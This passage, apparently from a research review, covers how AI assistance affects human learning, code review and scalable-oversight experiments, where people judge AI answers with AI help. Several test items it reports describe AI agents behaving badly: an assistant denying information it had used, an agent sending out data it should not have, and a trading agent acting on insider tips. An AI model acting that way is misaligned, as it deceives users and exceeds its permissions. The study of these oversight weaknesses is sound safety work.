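AI agents did most of the work for the update, including choosing the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and so did a model from a different company. That model found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size, but the researchers acknowledge that two models can misread a paper in the same way.

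Most of the original experiments may also have given people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed all 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in the studies that did. Pairs outperformed the better of the human and the AI working alone when participants got both feedback and AI explanations, but tended to do worse than that baseline when they got explanations without feedback. These are comparisons between studies, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Still, people can hardly learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which ones were wrong, and alignment researchers often don't find out.

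Pairing a person with an AI can be worthwhile even if the pair is less accurate on average than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in medicine or bail decisions, the person may prevent a few rare but very harmful errors. That depends on how often the person catches the AI's mistakes (q0). Many of the experiments in the group's first review reported only overall accuracy, which doesn't show this rate.

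## Software engineers and AI lab staff who learn and work with AI

Alignment researchers spend much of their time programming, and many of the mistakes that could change their conclusions are in their code. The colonoscopy studies mostly tested whether experts lose a skill they already have. But many alignment researchers are still learning to program well, or need to learn an unfamiliar tool for their next project, and they now learn with an assistant that can write the whole script.

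### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how such an assistant affects learning. The study recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, including writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution.

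Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, what a piece of code does, and what is wrong with code that fails. Programmers who had the assistant averaged about 50%, compared with about 67% for those without it. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

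The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz was testing. The comparison between question types was not part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. The difference in debugging still matters for alignment research, because someone who has never seen how a library fails will find it harder to notice when a model misuses it.

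The experiment measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, not the loss of skills they already had. Participants also had little reason to learn, since they were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as possible. A researcher who expects to use a library for months might take more care, though one with a deadline the next day might not.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups:

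| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
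| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who kept asking the AI to debug or check their code were the slowest and learned the least. The AI was doing the checking, even if they felt they were being careful. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But the participants chose how to use AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so these scores don't show that AI does no harm to people who keep thinking. Suppose the top 12 would have scored 80% without AI. The other 12 would then have scored about 54%, if all 24 would have matched the 67% average of the programmers without AI, and AI would have lowered the two halves' scores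 by 11 and 21 points. If the top 12 would have scored 69% anyway, AI made no difference to their scores and lowered the others' by 32 points. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer to the truth.

### Trials with other learners

Access to AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On tests without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the same day and 0.21 higher a week later. The same-day figure is probably too high, because more of the AI group broke the rules during that test. It falls to 0.15 without the students who admitted it. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the 0.21 result could more easily be due to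 chance (p = 0.068).

The students had better reasons to learn than Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Their instructions called learning the main task, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. Only 9% of those who used AI mainly had it do the work, and their essays were no better a week later than those of students without AI. The tests also covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain well, whereas people may learn debugging mostly by getting stuck.

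In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. Partway through a session of about 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

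In the first experiment, the people who'd had AI solved 17 percentage points fewer of these last problems. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could pass that test without knowing how to do fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before anyone had AI, and the gap was 6 points.

| What people learned or practiced | Unaided score after having AI | Unaided score without AI beforehand |
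|---|---|---|
| A Python library (Shen and Tamkin) | about 50% | about 67% |
| A new topic, same day (Contractor and Reyes) | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| The same topic, a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension (third experiment) | 76% | 89% |

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The group that had AI had practiced less, and some of them seem to have stopped trying. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8% of the last questions, compared with 1% for the others, and their pay did not depend on their answers. This looks more like lowered vigilance than lost skill, and nobody tested whether it lasted until the next day.

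In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This fits Shen and Tamkin's pattern, but here too people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no assistant. Those two groups worked under nearly the same conditions, so the 12-point difference probably reflects who the non-users were, or chance. Some of the 11-point difference between hints and answers could have the same cause.

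A fairer test would assign the kind of help at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research and describes three trials that did so. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students practicing mathematics either ordinary GPT-4 or a version that offered hints instead of solutions. On a later exam without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without it, while those who had used the hints version showed no detectable loss. This is the best evidence that the kind of help matters, though it comes from teenagers learning school mathematics. Fan points out that even these trials assigned only the kind of help, so students could still use a hint passively.

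In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) instead varied the score penalty for getting help. Their 124 participants put six objects in order by following a set of logical rules. Midway through the session, some could give up a small part of their score to see the right place for one object. Afterwards, all the groups were equally accurate without help, but people who'd had help at the lowest penalty took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who'd had none. The evidence that low-penalty help slowed their improvement is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). Participants improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. How often they asked made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for this.

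### People who already have the skill

AI assistance may be less of a risk to the skills of established experts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better on a later task without it than senior lawyers who had never had it. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Perhaps someone who already knows what a good draft looks like can learn from the AI's draft, while a beginner may just accept it.

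Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete. The data didn't show who used AI, so Yao looked for traces that AI might leave, such as more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After the release of ChatGPT, users with more of these traces improved slightly less, a difference of about 6% of the average gain. The study found no clear link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. But someone who practices on easy problems also solves more of them on the first attempt and probably learns less, so the traces may not come from AI.

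### The paradox of supervision

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work. More than half used it every day for debugging, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst.

Some employees worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. One employee explained that when you debug a hard problem yourself, you read a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but you learn how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so you learn much less. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a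 talented junior colleague, because it took experience to see what was wrong with it.

Other employees weren't worried. One agreed that their skills were fading but said they could get them back if they ever needed to. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it implies that programming will one day go back to how it was before AI.

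Like the argument about open surgery, these answers are less convincing when people need the skill to check the AI's work. Someone who can't write a chart from memory finds out as soon as they try and can relearn it, but someone who has become worse at spotting bugs may not find out, because they get no feedback on the bugs they miss.

Several employees compared the change to earlier ones in programming, when newer languages began managing a computer's memory and people stopped doing it by hand. Most programmers lost that skill, and few miss it. But those languages handle memory reliably enough that a programmer rarely has to check the result. If models become that reliable at writing research code, the paradox will matter much less.

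Some staff sometimes deliberately solve problems without Claude, and one said this "helps me keep myself sharp". It may well help, but Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so the survey can't show whether it does, or whether the worried employees had lost any skill. Asking colleagues fewer questions may matter just as much for catching errors, because a colleague who answers a question may also notice that it rests on a mistake. One employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now go to Claude, and a senior engineer said that junior staff ask for help less often.

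The survey was also not anonymous, and everyone who answered works for the company that sells Claude, which may have made them more positive about it. Employees with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part, because about half of the respondents answered posts on internal message channels and the rest were the 31% who replied out of 207 people messaged directly. The responses date from August 2025, and employees can probably hand over much more of their work to today's models.

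### Misjudging one's own speed

A survey like Anthropic's relies on people knowing how AI affects them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested whether developers know how AI affects their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

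These experts had just done similar work with and without AI, and on average they still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. An alignment researcher who feels that AI makes them more careful could be just as mistaken, particularly since missed errors are harder to notice than lost hours. But people do not always misjudge AI's effect. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, the average answer from those who'd had access to AI was close to the measured effect.

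The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 who had also taken part in the first experiment, and 4% less for the new recruits, though both results could be due to chance. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those in the study held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it.

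There is no comparable update on how well people judge their own speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR staff reported the smallest gain in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier result may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

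### Twice as many changes and the same share undone

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied company records instead of asking people. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review before they are added to the product). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

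By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, allowed for changes that affected the whole company, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. Part of the remaining increase may also come from AI, for example if better models helped everyone at once.

The number of reviewers did not keep up with the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

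With so much less human review, we might expect more bad code to get through. One sign of this would be more reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. That is reassuring up to a point, but for a change to end in a revert, it must contain an error, somebody must notice the error, and they must decide to undo the change instead of repairing it:

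share reverted = share with an error × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors undone

A flat share of reverts can therefore hide a large rise in missed errors. In this invented example, twice as many changes contain a serious error but people notice only half as large a share of them:

| Per 1,000 changes | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a serious error | 40 | 80 |
| Somebody notices the error | 20 | 20 |
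| Somebody undoes the change | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody notices the error | 20 | 60 |

The share of changes reverted is 1% in both columns, but the number of unnoticed errors has tripled. The last term in the formula could also have changed. AI makes repairs quick to write, so developers may now repair faulty changes they would once have undone.

The revert figures are evidence against a wave of obvious failures, because customers use this company's product every day and will complain about a crash whether or not anyone reviewed the code. He et al. conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. No customers would complain about a wrong number in an alignment experiment, so a flat rate of corrections in a research team would be much weaker evidence that its work was sound.

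Another figure from the same company is less reassuring. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The increase would be good news if developers were mostly clearing a backlog of old bugs, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

Data from other companies point to more errors. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had both grown several times faster than output. More code should mean more bugs per developer even if its quality stays the same, but it would not by itself raise incidents per pull request. These figures are not from a controlled study, so other changes at those companies may explain them.

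A team could measure missed errors more directly by picking 50 accepted changes at random each month and having someone review them again, slowly and without seeing the first review. If the second reviewer finds serious errors in five of them, the first reviewers missed serious errors in roughly one in ten accepted changes. The true rate is probably higher, since the second reviewer will miss some too.

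### Less reading at AI organizations

Human review of code is also declining at organizations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 of them. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per line on these pull requests, and 54% fewer on the others, than in early 2024, before AI tools were in use.

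The fall in both groups could mean that reviewers have become less attentive to everything. But the study could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, so the other group probably also contains a lot of AI-written code. Comments per line would also fall if AI writes longer code for the same job. And a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting on it.

Reviewers also use AI to decide what to read. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. An accurate explanation from AI can help a reviewer find an error they would otherwise have missed. But reviewers who rely on AI to choose where they look can miss errors in changes it doesn't flag, just as people using the mammography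 software missed cancers it didn't mark.

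## People who check AI answers with AI help

People increasingly have to judge work by AI systems that can do the task better than they can, as when they review AI-written code. Researchers call methods for this "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight", and most of these methods give the human judge help from an AI. Several groups have measured whether the help works. Their participants were mostly people hired online, not researchers. But the tasks, which include checking facts, finding bugs and deciding whether an AI's message is deceptive, resemble alignment work more closely than reading mammograms does.

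### Questioning an unreliable assistant

If an AI outperformed every human at a task, nobody could grade an experiment on overseeing it. Experimenters usually avoid this problem with "sandwiching", a design Cotra proposed in 2021. They pick a task that an AI does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the AI without expert help, and the experimenters then grade those answers against the experts'.

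Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version of this, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 exam questions on academic and professional subjects and 100 questions about short stories they did not have time to read in full. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. On both tasks, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. None of the chatbot trials with doctors found this complementarity, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

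The result comes from only eight people, though. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group because that person did so well alone. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided, while the other four scored 57%. Excluding experts is consistent with the study's design.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined these conversations and reached a less hopeful conclusion. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. The gap was larger in a replication (3.6 and 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

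An invented example shows how far that strategy can go. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40% of the questions and is right on 95% of those, while the model is right on 70% of questions of every kind. With four options to guess from, the participant alone would score

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 25% = 53%

and by deferring to the model on everything else would score

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%

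That beats the model by 10 points, although the participant never checked anything the model wrote. If a later model is right 95% of the time, the pair also scores 95% and no longer beats the model.

The evidence that people did this is indirect. They probably talk longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if talking helped. The number of messages also had no link to accuracy on the short stories, where the pairs beat the model too.

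To take away the advantage of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues tested people on topics that most know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Each person had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right. That is a correction rate (q0) of 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

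In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the answer by asking about it in different ways. So questioning a model can expose its mistakes when its answers are inconsistent, but it would work badly on a model that makes the same mistake however people ask.

### Arguments for both answers, and research afterwards

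Half of the participants in this experiment first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. But they did clearly better on the questions where the model was wrong (p < 0.001). If the whole 4-point gap came from those questions, which were a quarter of the total, the gap there would be about 16 points.

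This is one of the more encouraging results on oversight, because the arguments seem to have raised q0 without obviously lowering q1, the agreement rate on correct answers. But the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and each participant contributed only one such question. The people who saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because the others trusted a model that was right three times out of four, which scores well on average.

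In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and let them look things up. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, gave a new probability, and then did about 20 minutes of online research before giving a final one. The freelancers knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

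Participants with the list scored no better (73%) than those without it (74%), while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Twenty minutes of searching made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on the questions where it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what you already believe. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion as well.

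Another explanation is that the questions were misleading, and people who never saw GPT-4's answer would have found the same web pages and drawn the same wrong conclusion. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how confident people without AI became in the same wrong answers. The study included ten people who worked without AI, but it reports only their overall accuracy, which was 73%.

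Those ten people's scores also varied much more than the others' did, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. We would expect this if seeing the AI's answer lowers careful participants' scores and raises careless ones', until everyone scores about as well as the AI. But ten people is a very small sample, and the researchers recruited them separately.

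In the version they published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Critics that point at bugs

An AI can also help by pointing out problems in a piece of work instead of defending it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of this. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code that ChatGPT had written.

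Most code has no known serious bug, so it is hard to tell whether a review missed something. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. They asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then compared several reviews of the same code, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the critic.

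CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they did not know the software libraries involved. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to a human's in 63% of cases.

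To test people and CriticGPT together, the researchers filled in the review form with CriticGPT's comments and let the human reviewer edit them. These teams wrote more complete reviews than people alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how much harm false alarms do. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the teams did not outperform the AI alone, which is right for the number of bugs found. McAleese and colleagues count the drop in false alarms as an improvement, which is also reasonable, since a developer who keeps investigating bugs that don't exist will stop reading the reviews.

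When the reviewers edited the form, they often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them as they were, but less often added their own. Reviewing this way protects a team against errors of commission but much less against errors of omission, because a bug that CriticGPT didn't mention is likely to stay unmentioned.

AI review of code has since become routine at some companies, but research on AI critics has produced more mixed results. Recchia and colleagues cite work showing that language models often fail to demonstrate what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can solve the problem from scratch. Several groups have tested debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge. According to Shi and colleagues, debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as the text of a story.

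### Search results without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know which parts of an AI's output help a person and which mislead them. Their raters judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. The researchers built an AI to help the raters. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what the quotations meant for each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could then show different parts of this output to different raters.

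The experiment had ten versions with about 72 raters each, and in one version the raters had no AI help. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The AI's verdict was right on only 60.5% of these.

| What the raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
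| The same, plus explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is not a published figure, but it follows from the others in its row.)

The last two rows differ only in whether raters saw the AI's reasoning and conclusion. Seeing these made raters more accurate when the AI was right but far less accurate when it was wrong. Also showing the confidence score changed this little, even though the score was fairly reliable and raters saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be mistaken. A bonus for accurate raters did not reduce the overreliance either.

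When raters saw only the search results and quotations, the AI had done the tedious work and left the judgment to them. Jain and colleagues think this evidence may often be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, which would explain why showing it did no harm on the sentences the AI got wrong.

The gain from 67.3% to 73.3% was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it was the only significant result in nine comparisons with unaided raters. When the researchers repeated the comparison with bonuses, raters with the evidence scored 72.4% and those without it scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

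Showing evidence alone can be the worse choice. In the table, adding the explanation and verdict raises accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by about 19 when the AI is wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, the fuller display would give higher overall accuracy wherever the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, though it would still leave more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

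The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved at the task and scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers would have to keep adapting the help as people improve.

One of the ten versions was a short debate, in which raters saw one full analysis arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. This caused no overreliance, but it did not help either, and raters scored 64.9%. Many may have ignored the debate because it had twice as much text as any other version. The two arguments in Recchia's first experiment seem to have worked better, but those participants spent about seven minutes on each question and could ask the model about what they had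 read.

Recchia's freelancers also had search results but did not benefit from them in the same way, most likely because they had already read GPT-4's answer when they began to search. Their questions were also harder, so the comparison is only suggestive. A researcher who wants evidence-only help with a set of transcripts could ask the model for the relevant passages and not for a conclusion.

### Candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks

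The largest study of this kind, by Shi and colleagues, came out in October 2026. In it, 416 raters hired online made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Many of the items resemble the work of alignment researchers. For instance, raters decided whether an AI's last message was deceptive, whether an agent had acted suspiciously during a task, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Other datasets tested factual knowledge, reasoning and fairness.

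Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 65.3%, but often on different items:

- On 12.7% of items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong.
- On 15.5%, Sonnet was right and the committee was wrong.

Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would therefore score 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7). People added more here than a second AI would have. On a set of test items, always picking the right answer when either Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash had it would score 74.9%, while doing the same with either model and the committee would score 78% to 79%. The committees were less accurate than either model, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes than the two models' mistakes did with each other.

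The researchers tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each and without marking a preferred one. In the second, Gemini broke the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, and the rater could change them. The table compares each kind of help with the answers of the model that provided it.

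| Help | Committee right where the model was wrong (q0) | Committee right where the model was right (q1) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | about 76% → 84% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | about 78% → 89% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees with help corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Of the roughly 1,370 items Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees got about 500 right, while committees choosing from three candidate answers got about 280. Someone who always picked correctly between Sonnet's answer and the committee's would score about 78% with the unaided committees and 72% with the aided ones.

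Offering several candidates rarely helped people notice that the model's favorite was wrong. On deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have done better, so Sonnet's reasons probably made its favorite look best even though nobody told the raters which one it was. On some of these items, the wrong answer may also look better to everyone.

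The subtasks were meant to give people the parts the model was unsure of. But on one dataset of cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. In most sessions, the rater had nothing left to answer and only reviewed what Gemini had written.

One of the deception items shows how AI help can mislead raters. An AI assistant had told a user which statement about eating disorders fitted their "demographic trend", and its answer only made sense if the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about that. All three unaided raters recognized this reply as deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the reply was truthful, and it listed the correct reading as an alternative. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's answers called the reply honest.

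In another item, a trading agent bought shares after getting insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The correct label was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters chose it. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all chose "deceptive", but were less confident than the unaided raters. They seem to have deferred to Sonnet despite having doubts.

### How far to trust the drop in corrections

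These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned between them. Only 11 people rated the household robot items without help, so a few careful raters could have raised that group's score.

The number of raters per item also matters, because larger committees vote more accurately. On one dataset, leftover data from an earlier collection gave the unaided committees about seven votes per question, while the other committees had three. The AI help, which had seemed useful, then looked harmful until the researchers noticed and removed the extra votes.

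Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The researchers required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct. If 10% were wrong, and the model had been right on all of those items, they would make up more than a quarter of its apparent errors. Raters who correctly agreed with the model on those items would be counted as having missed a mistake. Shi and colleagues found at least one such case, in which raters had seemed to overrely on the AI's verdict that a transcript was "suspicious". When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had sent out data it should not have.

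I still think the help probably lowered q0. It fell by about 15 points with two different methods and two different models, and mislabeled items would have to be very common to explain a drop that large. Jain's raters, who came from one pool that the researchers divided into groups, showed the same pattern when they saw the AI's explanation and verdict.

The average also combines very different results across tasks. Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on the fairness questions. Three candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions, where Sonnet had to suggest answers without searching the web. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, unaided committees were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with three candidates and 84.9% with subtasks. Committees with help were better at approving safe plans, but in oversight it is usually worse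 to approve an unsafe plan than to reject a safe one.

### Choosing between the person and the AI

If AI help makes people's mistakes more like the AI's, it might be better to have the person and the AI answer separately and then pick one answer. Agarwal reached a similar conclusion from an analysis of chest X-rays. Knowing which answer to pick is difficult.

In Shi's data, suppose a chooser picks the right side a fraction c of the time when only one side is right. Its gain over using Sonnet for everything, in percentage points, is

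gain = 12.7 × c − 15.5 × (1 − c)

| How often the chooser picks the right side (c) | Gain over Sonnet alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.4 points |
| 55% | 0 |
| 70% | +4.2 points |
| 100% | +12.7 points |

Sonnet is right in slightly more of these disagreements than the committee is, so a person choosing between their answers has to be right 55% of the time to do as well as someone who always chooses Sonnet's.

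Shi and colleagues tried using confidence to choose between the models' answers and the human ones. They measured the models' confidence in several ways, such as asking for it directly or checking how often five attempts gave the same answer. They measured the committees' confidence by how much the raters agreed. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing this way was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

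Confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% when confidence was measured by agreement within the committees. Rescaling the scores so that "80% confident" meant right 80% of the time did not fix this, because rescaling barely changes how the answers rank.

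The most harmful errors were the model's confident ones. On unsafe instructions to the household robot, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. As a result, the combined system missed 39 corrections that the committee could have supplied. In the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, using consistency to decide who should answer missed most of the useful human corrections. So did having a language model read each question and decide.

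Jain and colleagues had more success with the same idea. Their AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 raised the total to 89.3%:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

When the raters also had the search results and quotations, the total rose to 91.3%, better than either the AI or people alone. Part of that gain may come from practice, since many of these raters had done the task before. In the later round, the combination did almost as well with unaided raters (90.3%) as with raters who had the evidence (90.5%).

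### Why one study succeeded and the other did not

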